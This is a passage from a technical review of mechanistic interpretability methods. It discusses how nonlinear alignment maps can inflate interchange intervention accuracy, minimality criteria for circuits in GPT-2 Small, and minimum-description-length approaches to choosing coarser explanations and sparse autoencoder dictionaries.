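3. Use 5 as the base and 12 as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result is (12, 5), which no input produces.
4. Translate (12, 5) back into a network state. Nothing has yet settled which state this should be, so choose one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

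There are 81 × 80 = 6,480 mixed pairs like (12, 5), and each needs its own state to keep the map reversible. There are always enough states, because infinitely many states of the layer lead to each output. For algorithms with several variables, the full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

Whoever builds this map must work out the algorithm's answer to all 6,480 swaps in advance. The network contributes very little, since it only has to turn each state into the output the builder chose it for. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting and point out that the proof doesn't show anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

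### Maps that researchers can learn

They therefore tested how flexible a map has to be in practice. They compared maps that use whole neurons, linear maps like those in DAS, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network.

The networks trained on the equality task had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the IIA of the usual algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stores the two comparisons disappeared. Non-linear maps reached an IIA above 80 percent even in untrained networks with random connection strengths.

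The exception was the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, whose IIA stayed around 50 percent with all three kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1,000 examples, it reached 99 percent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55 percent. They suspect that the map was too small for such a complicated task. By the network's third layer, the closest states with the same values for both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest states with different values. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The network's states still encoded the objects' identities, but only in minute differences that a map would have to magnify.

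A second task is a stronger test because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The network receives six objects, and the correct answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm, *And-Or-And*, checks for each outer pair whether both it and the middle pair match, then returns True if either check succeeds. The other, *And-Or*, first checks whether either outer pair matches, then returns True if the middle pair matches as well. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm, with the algorithm's variables in the second layer. The table gives the approximate IIA in that layer.

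| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | 1 | 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | Non-linear | 1 | Close to 1 |
| And-Or | Linear | 0.65 | 1 |
| And-Or | Non-linear | 1 | 1 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps could hardly distinguish it from its rival.

The experiments on language models used the name-completion task from the dispute over subspace patching. The algorithm has one two-valued variable that records which of the two names in the sentence is repeated, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The sizes ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learn the task, but the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent in randomly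 initialized models of every size.

A model that can't do the task violates the fifth assumption. That assumption matters because a map and its inverse cancel out on a run without a swap, so no map can correct a wrong answer there. But when every test includes a swap, the map can supply the right answer itself.

Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The largest model started to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

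### Detail hidden in the map

The explanations of the trained and untrained Pythia models each have a single variable with two values, so they are equally simple if we count only variables and values. But connecting that variable to the model takes a multi-layer neural network for the untrained model, while a linear map is almost enough for the trained one. The difference is even clearer in the 81-input example, where the two-valued variable comes with a table of 6,480 answers. By comparison, a rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 adjustable angles, however many inputs there are.

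A coarse model can therefore look proportional because the map contains the detail that the model leaves out. This weakens the argument that a perfect score guarantees proportionality. The screening-off condition still formally holds, but in the proof it holds because the states in step 4 were chosen to satisfy it, so it is not evidence that the network itself is insensitive to the differences between realizers.

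The rule of choosing the coarsest faithful model has a similar problem. If every algorithm for a task is faithful to every network that meets the assumptions, the coarsest of these algorithms is the same for all networks with room for it, and we could find it by studying the task alone. Méloux and colleagues had already shown that one small network can have thousands of faithful explanations, but that network still ruled out some candidates.

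Merging redundant values remains safe. In the hand-built equality network, going from seven values to two doesn't require a more flexible map, because both variables use the same four neurons and the same swaps, and only the labels on the activity patterns change. The problem arises when researchers compare algorithms with different variables, or look for a variable in different layers, because each candidate may then need its own map.

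### Accepting the result

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that the theorem revives an old dispute in the philosophy of computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that the claim that a physical system implements a program is trivial if all it requires is that the system's states can be mapped onto the program's. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this by adding a causal requirement that the system also respond correctly to interventions. Sutter and colleagues' result implies that this requirement isn't enough if any map is allowed.

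Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence because their minimal notion of implementation requires only control, which even a contrived map provides. Someone who values explanations only for the control they provide therefore has no reason to reject such a map. Limiting which maps are allowed would require another basis, such as a theory of which properties are natural or of what makes a state a representation.

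Control also does not establish where a network represents something. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, for reversible rewritings in general, two models can agree under all matched interventions even when it is unclear which part of the lower-level model corresponds to which high-level variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also emphasize that the maps were hard to learn, even with multi-layer reversible networks. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity. But Sutter and colleagues did learn maps for the equality variables and for the name-completion task, including in untrained networks. The difficulty of learning a map therefore rules out only some bad explanations.

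### Limiting researchers to linear maps

Most researchers avoid the problem by using only linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses DAS to look for each variable in a small set of linear directions within a layer of a Llama model.

One reason for this restriction doesn't depend on the scores it produces. A typical layer starts by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so it can read information stored along a linear direction in one step. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention that neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb, assuming that another part of the brain could easily use information if a linear method can decode it.

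However, they cite exceptions to the rule in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a vector stores which symbol appeared and the vector's size stores the symbol's position in the sequence, so a linear search would miss part of the mechanism. They know of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. That is only weak evidence that there are none, because most searches have used linear methods.

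Sutter and colleagues were tempted to favor linear maps because the scores of these maps closely followed the Pythia model's performance, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Choosing a type of map because its scores look plausible would be circular, since we are supposed to use the scores to judge which explanations are plausible. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly "learn the task".

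In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) set a stricter limit by requiring maps to be linear and have a bounded norm, which prevents them from magnifying tiny differences arbitrarily. They argue that some restriction is necessary because otherwise the question of whether two networks work the same way has a trivial answer.

They also tested a linear-map method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The networks' task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. The method compares how well a linear map translates between two networks' internal states, and uses this to score how hard it is to tell their algorithms apart. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score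 was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting.

With this kind of calibration, researchers can avoid the circularity by choosing the type of map that identifies known algorithms, then applying it to networks whose algorithms they don't know. But networks with known algorithms may store their variables in an unusually simple way. In the And-Or experiments, for example, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to keep the algorithm's variables in fixed groups of neurons, which practically guaranteed that a simple map would find them. An ordinary network might store the same variables in a form that only a more flexible map could recover.

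### Random networks and new inputs

Instead of limiting the map, researchers can check whether the same method also finds an explanation in a network with the same architecture but random connection strengths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this check. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

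The check may need only 20 random networks. If a trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. Researchers can also randomize only part of a network or use a partly trained copy, depending on what they want to rule out.

In the name-completion task, a perfect score with the eight-layer map is no evidence about the trained model, because the untrained model gets the same score. The near-perfect score with a linear map is better evidence, because linear maps scored lower on the untrained model.

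Changing the test inputs also helped distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps no longer worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had apparently memorized facts about particular names.

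A bad map can pass a test on new inputs, because a map that computes the algorithm itself can generalize as well as a network that does. In the equality task, the objects were random lists of numbers, so nearly all of those in the test were new. Non-linear maps still scored above 80 percent in random networks. They can't have done this by memorizing objects, so they had probably learned to do the comparison themselves.

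Comparison with random networks also does little to help choose between two algorithms that both fit a trained network. In the six-object task, non-linear maps often scored above 0.8 in random networks, but in networks trained to use one of the algorithms, they scored close to 1 for both. Both algorithms could therefore beat the random networks, even though one was wrong. The scores differed between the two algorithms only when the maps were restricted to simpler ones.

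The best independent reasons for restricting the map are that later layers can easily read linear directions and that linear maps have identified known algorithms. Both reasons favor simple maps, but neither determines exactly how simple a map must be. Researchers can avoid drawing a sharp line by testing each high-level model with several types of map and reporting the simplest type that works, or by penalizing the map's complexity, measured in bits. A two-valued variable that needs only a rotation is then a simpler explanation than one that needs an eight-layer network, even if both have an IIA of 1.

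## Whether minimality requirements on circuits penalize superfluous detail

Many researchers who study circuits require a circuit to be *minimal*, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. This limits how much an explanation contains, but it does not fully provide the penalty on superfluous detail that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) lacks, because an explanation can still describe each part of a minimal circuit in too much detail.

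### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out three criteria that later research on circuits adopted and extended. They studied how GPT-2 Small performs *indirect object identification*, the name-completion task that later featured in the dispute over subspace patching. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To their knowledge, their study was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behavior of a language model from end to end.

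They focused on *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, each only at particular positions, so it includes 1.1 percent of all head-position combinations. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. *S-inhibition heads* use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John". These later heads, called *name movers*, then copy the remaining name to the output.

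To run the circuit by itself, they replaced the activity of every other head with its average on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Let $F$ be the average amount by which the score for the right name exceeds the score for the wrong one. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit after removing a set of heads $K$. The criteria are:

- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
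- *Completeness*: for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small, so the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- *Minimality*: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other heads in it for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so $v$ makes a difference once $K$ is gone.

The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, or 87 percent of the model's score. The circuit did worse on completeness. Random removals revealed no problem, but a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09. For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a set $K$ for every head such that removing the head changed the score by at least 1 percent of the model's original 3.56.

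The minimality criterion lets researchers remove other components before testing a given one, because networks can contain spare parts. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits and answers correctly if either works. Removing one changes nothing, but it would be wrong to call both unnecessary. GPT-2 Small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name movers, performance fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They added eight of these *backup* heads to the circuit. One of them passes the minimality test only after every other name mover is removed, along with two heads that make the right answer less likely. Removing it then lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

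This criterion resembles the non-redundancy condition but applies to heads instead of values. A head must make a difference in at least one context, but the contexts include damage that never occurs in ordinary use, so a head that normally does nothing can pass.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads that left out the backup heads and some others. It differed from the model by only 0.1, which made it more faithful than the full circuit. They still preferred the full circuit because removing heads at random easily showed that the simpler one was incomplete. Whether the backup heads are superfluous depends on the question. They add little to an explanation of how the model normally completes the sentence, but they are needed to explain what happens when the name movers fail.

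### Setting a price on each connection

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with a program called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backward from the output, testing one connection $e$ at a time. It replaces what the connection carries with what it would carry on a different input, and removes the connection for good if

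$$D(M \,\|\, C \setminus \{e\}) - D(M \,\|\, C) < \tau.$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. ACDC keeps a connection only if removing it would increase $D$ by at least $\tau$. The increases from the connections it does remove can add up. Each is less than $\tau$, so after $n$ removals we know only that their total is less than $n\tau$.

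In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC did less well on indirect object identification, where the circuit found by hand has 1,041 connections. Some heads in that circuit make the model less confident in the right answer. ACDC recovered them only when the threshold was very small, and missed them entirely when it measured the preference for the right name instead of the divergence. A size penalty can therefore remove working parts of the mechanism if the accuracy measure gives their contribution little or no weight.

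### Testing circuits for unnecessary connections

How small must an effect be before a connection counts as unnecessary? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, answered this by comparing a circuit's connections with ones that are probably useless:

1. Add a random path through the network to the circuit.
2. Remove one of the new connections and measure how much performance changes.
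3. Repeat this many times to learn how much the removal of a useless connection typically matters.
4. Remove a connection from the original circuit. Call it unnecessary if the data rule out that its removal matters more than 90 percent of the removals in step 3.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits for minimality, two built into small networks by programmers and four discovered in trained networks. Both built-in circuits and the two discovered in toy models passed, but the two discovered in GPT-2 Small failed. The researchers could remove about 20 percent of the connections from GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification circuit, and about half from its manually identified circuit for predicting later years, with little effect on faithfulness.

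The first of these circuits had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but that test removed heads, often after other heads had already been removed. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit, so a connection that matters only as a backup looks unnecessary. Their test also compares a circuit's connections with random ones. One circuit passed because the random connections had almost no effect, even though a few of its own connections could still be removed.

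### Scoring many sizes at once

The 2025 benchmark *MIB* avoids choosing a threshold by testing circuits of many sizes. A discovery method ranks the connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1 percent, 0.2 percent, 0.5 percent and so on up to all of them. Faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures the preference for the right answer and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. A circuit that matches the model scores 1. Two summaries combine the results over $k$, the share of connections kept:

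$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task (higher is better), and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the model's (0 is best). On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the CMD was 0.75 for randomly ranked connections, 0.38 for a method that kept or removed whole components, and 0.02 for the best method, which tested every connection separately.

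CMD penalizes size. If circuits had a faithfulness of 0 below some size and 1 above it, CMD would equal that size as a share of the network. But the penalty is very small for circuits that are already sparse. In a network with 32,000 connections, needing 136 connections instead of 68 would add about 0.002 to CMD. Mueller and colleagues, who built the benchmark, describe their treatment of minimality as useful mainly for comparing methods, not as an absolute measure.

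CPR can reward a circuit for behaving differently from the model. Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 2.43 for one entry in their 2025 competition, which means that, on average, its circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the whole model did, relative to the empty circuit. Leaving out components that push against the right answer helps raise CPR. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method can get a worse CMD for correctly finding such components, because including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

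### Four meanings of "minimal"

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, which they illustrate with a network that has six components and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Component 1 holds $x_2$. Components 2 and 3 each hold $x_1$. Components 4 and 5 are 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. Component 6 is always 0. The network returns 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the output is always $x_2$.

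| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 alone |

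Pruning one component at a time works badly here. It removes component 6 and then stops, because removing any one of the other five would change the output for some input. This leaves five components when one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeated passes guarantee only local minimality and may require a number of checks proportional to the square of the network's size. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which looks for circuits in models that find mathematical formulas for data, uses a similar standard, requiring each single removal to lower performance by at least a chosen amount.

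Even subset-minimality doesn't single out one circuit. Component 1 alone is one minimal circuit, and pairing component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5 gives four more. These four differ only in which duplicates they use, so choosing between them doesn't affect the amount of detail. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found many interchangeable circuits in language models, suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable result, but it could discard both duplicates in a pair if each appears in only half of the runs.

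A circuit can also contain surplus detail because the inputs are too varied. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average over all examples of a task and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles every example the same way. If a model uses one mechanism for half the examples and another for the rest, the combined circuit can be minimal even though much of it is unused on any given input.

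### What replaces the missing parts

All of these tests depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect object identification circuit with different replacements in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The original score of 87 percent came from replacing whole heads with averages, while distinguishing between positions in the text. When they replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Using activity from another sentence instead of an average lowered the scores, as did ignoring positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

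One of their examples shows that whether a part is necessary can depend on the replacement used. A small network computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing this information with what the connection carries on another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, and the connection is then necessary.

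Both answers are right, because the two tests compare the network with different alternatives. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros for studying what makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and averages for studying what makes it output one name rather than another. Proportionality similarly depends on the alternatives, as the scarlet and cyan paint chip example showed.

Later results confirm that these choices matter. In *MIB*, one method had a CMD of 0.03 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 when it searched with activity from other inputs, but 0.29 when it searched with averages. The final test also used activity from other inputs, which favored the first search. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared a strict test, which keeps only the selected connections, with a common looser one, which also keeps every other outgoing connection of the components they start from. Accuracy was up to 85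 percentage points higher on the looser test. A circuit can therefore look small and accurate when the researcher counts only the selected connections but tests many more.

### Idle components and idle distinctions

Even with a fixed replacement and the strictest kind of minimality, a circuit can keep superfluous detail in the values of its components. Suppose a network receives two digits and returns True if the first is larger. Its only intermediate component, $h$, holds the first digit minus the second, and the output is True if $h$ is positive. Fixing $h$ at a constant would make every output the same, so $h$ is essential, and a circuit that contains only $h$ is minimal in all four senses.

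But $h$ has 19 possible values, from −9 to 9, and the output depends only on whether the value is positive. A researcher can describe the component with 19 values or with two. Both descriptions have an IIA of 1 and use the same component and connections, so they are the same size by every measure of circuit size. If all pairs of digits are equally likely, the 19-valued variable has an entropy of about 4.03 bits and the two-valued one about 0.99. About three-quarters of the information in the detailed variable is therefore surplus, and pruning can't remove it. Pruning at a finer scale doesn't help either, because $h$ can be a single neuron.

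Of the three operations that make up an alignment map, minimality is closest to marginalization. The two agree when a component contributes nothing to the output. When it does contribute, pruning discards its contribution, while marginalization builds it into the next step. A researcher can marginalize $h$ by linking the two digits directly to the output, but can't prune it. This is an advantage of minimality for someone who wants to know how the network works, because pruning keeps the components that contribute to the output, while choosing the coarsest faithful model can reduce an explanation to a bare link between input and output.

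Researchers who want to merge values have to do so separately. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, for example, defines an explanation as a circuit plus a mapping that specifies which activity counts as which value, and the size of the circuit does not limit the mapping. Conmy and colleagues likewise leave interpreting the components until after ACDC has finished pruning.

Wang and colleagues took this step for the four S-inhibition heads. They suspected that only two things about the heads' output mattered: which name is repeated (the token signal) and where that name first appears (the position signal). To test this, they replaced the heads' output with output from sentences in which they had altered one or both signals. The table shows the resulting preference for the right name.

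| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let $S_{pos}$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let $S_{tok}$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The formula $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$ then predicts the six results with an average error of 7 percent of the original score. A two-valued variable and a three-valued one can therefore replace the detailed activity of four heads. These results are averages over many sentences, so they don't show that every sentence with the same signals has the same effect. Still, proportionality calls for this kind of simplification, and making it doesn't change the heads' minimality scores.

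A penalty on information could discourage some of this detail. *IBCircuit* (2026) adds adjustable random noise to a language model and searches for the circuit that is most informative about the task and most compressed. If a component still works when noise is added to its activity, its exact value probably doesn't matter. In the digit example, mild noise would obscure the difference between 7 and 8 without affecting the output, but it could also turn 1 into 0, which does change the output. The method also still returns a set of components rather than a list of the values worth distinguishing.

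Minimality therefore rules out only some superfluous detail. It applies something like the non-redundancy condition to whole components, but not to the values each component can take. A researcher who wants a proportional explanation still has to merge redundant values after pruning, which doesn't change the size of the circuit.

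## Whether description length and compact proofs favor coarser explanations

Penalizing the explanation itself, rather than the size of the circuit, might discourage surplus values. Researchers have tried counting the bits needed to write down an explanation and the steps needed to prove from it that the network performs well.

### Counting bits

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats an explanation as a way of transmitting data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of an idealized pendulum. Instead of listing its position at every moment, someone can send an equation and the starting conditions. For a real pendulum, the sender would also have to correct the equation's errors. The total cost in bits is

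$$L(\text{data}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{explanation}),$$

where the last term is the cost of the corrections. The best explanation has the lowest total. If several explanations fit perfectly, the corrections cost nothing and the rule is simply to choose the shortest, which is how *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states it.

In causal abstraction, the data can be a network's outputs after a series of interchange interventions. The receiver knows the inputs and the swaps but not the outputs. For the hand-built equality network, the sender could describe the left pair of shapes with the two-valued variable or the seven-valued one. In a simple code, each label takes $\log_2 k$ bits if the variable has $k$ values, and each output takes one bit. The table rounds to whole bits and omits the bits that both versions need, such as those describing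 the right pair.

| What the sender has to state | Two values | Seven values |
|---|---|---|
| The value for each of the nine ordered pairs | 9 | 25 |
| The alignment map: a label for each of the seven activity patterns | 7 | 20 |
| The output for each value, when the right pair matches and when it doesn't | 4 | 14 |
| Corrections | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 59 |

Both versions have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, but the redundant distinctions cost 39 bits. This is the penalty that fidelity lacks.

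### When the coarser variable makes mistakes

For the network that always returns True when the left pair is a triangle followed by a pentagon, the usual two-valued variable is wrong in one test in 27 if all pairs are equally common. Correcting these errors takes about 0.23 bits per test on average. Giving that pair its own value removes the errors but adds 11 bits to the description.

| Values of the left-pair variable | Total after 10 tests | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
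|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 22 | 43 | 249 |
| Three | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Seven | 59 | 59 | 59 |

The preference switches from the two-valued variable to the three-valued one at about 50 tests. If the exceptional pair appeared in only one source in 1,000, it would switch at about 2,600 tests. The seven-valued variable is never preferred.

MDL therefore measures detail and error in a common unit, which approximate abstraction left the user to choose. But the weight of error relative to detail depends on the number of tests. That number has a natural meaning when data are scarce, whereas someone studying a network can run as many tests as they like. As tests accumulate, any recurring error eventually adds more to the description length than another value would. In this code, MDL then keeps the distinctions that affect the tested outputs and drops the rest, as the screening-off and non-redundancy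 conditions require.

### Paying for the alignment map

The sender could name each of the seven values after its activity pattern, so that the finer variable needs no separate labels. This would save 20 bits and reduce the finer variable's total to 39 bits, still well above 20.

In other cases this saving is enough to reverse the ranking. If the receiver needs only the step from the left-pair neurons to the output, the seven-valued variable takes 14 bits, one for each pattern in each of two contexts. The two-valued variable takes 11, with 7 to group the patterns and 4 to state the outputs. If the output depended on the left pair alone, the seven-valued variable would take 7 bits and the two-valued variable 9, even though six of the seven values had the same effect. Grouping states itself takes bits, so it shortens the description only if the algorithm uses the groups often enough.

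The map matters even more when candidate variables need different maps. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 angles, which take 960 bits at 8 bits each. The contrived map for the equality task, with the answers to 6,480 swaps built in, takes at least 6,480 bits if the sender lists one output per swap. Counting these bits shows how much detail the map contains. But the 39-bit difference between the two-valued and seven-valued variables is tiny by comparison, so small differences in grain matter only when the candidates share a map or have maps of nearly equal length.

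### Choosing a dictionary of features

Interpretability researchers have applied MDL mainly to *sparse autoencoders*. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers usually encouraged them to use as few features at a time as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, pointed out that this favors enormous dictionaries with a separate entry for almost everything. They proposed minimizing the description length instead, which is at most about

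$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits for each token (a word or word fragment). Here $L_0$ is the number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and $D$ is the size of the dictionary.

For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active features, 7 bits per strength and 25,000 dictionary entries, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 values directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need only one active feature, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, which doesn't follow from their formula. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93 percent of the variation in the layer's activity.

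These figures also leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which become negligible per token with enough data. With 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each, at 8 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary takes about 154 million bits. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so its savings would offset the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders of different widths with the same reconstruction error. Narrow ones learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

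They also worked out when a dictionary should have a separate feature for a combination. Suppose features A and B are each active 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, sending A and B separately takes 0.94 bits on average, while using three features ("only A", "only B" and "both") takes 0.95. If B is active in 80 percent of the cases where A is, the three features take only 0.69 bits. The three-feature version has fewer active features in both cases, so a sparsity rule would always choose it, whereas MDL chooses it only when the combination is common enough.

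A short description of a layer's activity is not necessarily a proportional account of its effects. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow researchers to measure error in either the activity or the later output. In the equality network, the distinctions among unequal pairs are superfluous only when error is measured in the output.

### Describing parameters instead of activity

More recent work applies the idea to a model's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that the model would need as few as possible on any one input, and so that removing any combination of the rest would not change how it worked on that input.

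The requirement about combinations rules out inventing a separate piece for every input in the dataset, chosen to produce exactly the model's output on that input. Each run would then need only one piece, but the collection would be a lookup table that would not explain how the model works. Such a collection fails the requirement because the pieces for other inputs interfere when they are left in place. The real decomposition meets the requirement only partly. A brief search for harmful combinations found ones with a limited effect on the model's output, but a search 16 times as long found ones that changed it drastically.

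The penalty used by Bushnaq and colleagues can also favor finer pieces. It is higher for one piece that is needed half the time than for two pieces that are each needed a quarter of the time, which favors splitting a piece that serves two unrelated purposes. They motivate this by arguing that frequently used pieces need more precise descriptions, because errors in them affect more outputs. They add that they want a short description of the computation, and that a short description of the parameters used on an input is only a proxy for it. They know of no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

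### What the compositional proposal minimizes

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set out a more general theory in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They treat the network's behavior as the data and measure both the complexity of the explanation and the information needed to correct it. Because researchers know exactly what the network computes, Gauderis and colleagues ask the user to set a limit on error and then look for the least complex explanation within that limit, rather than minimizing the sum of the two quantities.

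They cannot measure this complexity directly because it depends on who is reading the explanation, so they use an upper bound with two parts. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to describe how the components connect and what each one computes. *Interpretation complexity* is the number needed to relate those components to human concepts. Their method reduces only representation complexity. A more compact model counts as a better explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation.

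They give a worked example but no experiments. In the example, a small classifier uses 64 input features to identify an animal and its color. Describing each parameter takes 8 bits, and describing each component or connection takes 16.

| Description of the classifier | Components and connections | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large component | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and color parts that share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
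| Separate animal and color parts | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest description has three times as many components and connections as the longest. In this example, MDL favors opening the black box, whereas choosing the coarsest faithful model would leave it closed.

The strict version of the theory can still preserve unnecessary values. It requires the new description to reproduce each original component, so the part of the equality network that produces seven activity patterns would have to keep producing all seven. Gauderis and colleagues also allow a looser version that compares only the overall behavior. A researcher could then replace the seven patterns with two values, which would usually save bits.

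### How the language changes the answer

All of these totals depend on how many bits the code uses for each element of a description. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact constants in their example matter less than the direction of the result. That is true of the last two descriptions, since the one with separate parts has fewer connections as well as fewer parameters. But if the code used more than 75 bits for each component or connection, the single large component would be the shortest description of the three.

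The language can also change whether an exception justifies a finer variable. In the network that always returns True for a triangle and a pentagon, a third value took 11 bits. If the code can state exceptions conveniently, the sender can keep the two-valued variable and name the one combination of pairs that it gets wrong. There are 18 combinations of a left pair with a matching or non-matching right pair, so naming one takes about 4 bits, and "two values with one exception" becomes the shortest perfect description. This is close to the view of Geiger, Harding and Icard, who prefer the usual algorithm and treat the network's deviation from it as a mistake.

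Even the contrived alignment map can have a short description. For each of the 6,480 swaps, a program could search for an unused network state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. If the language lets the program run the network and the algorithm, this takes a few lines of code instead of thousands of bits. MDL therefore penalizes such maps only if the sender must write them out, or if the code length counts the computation as well as the program.

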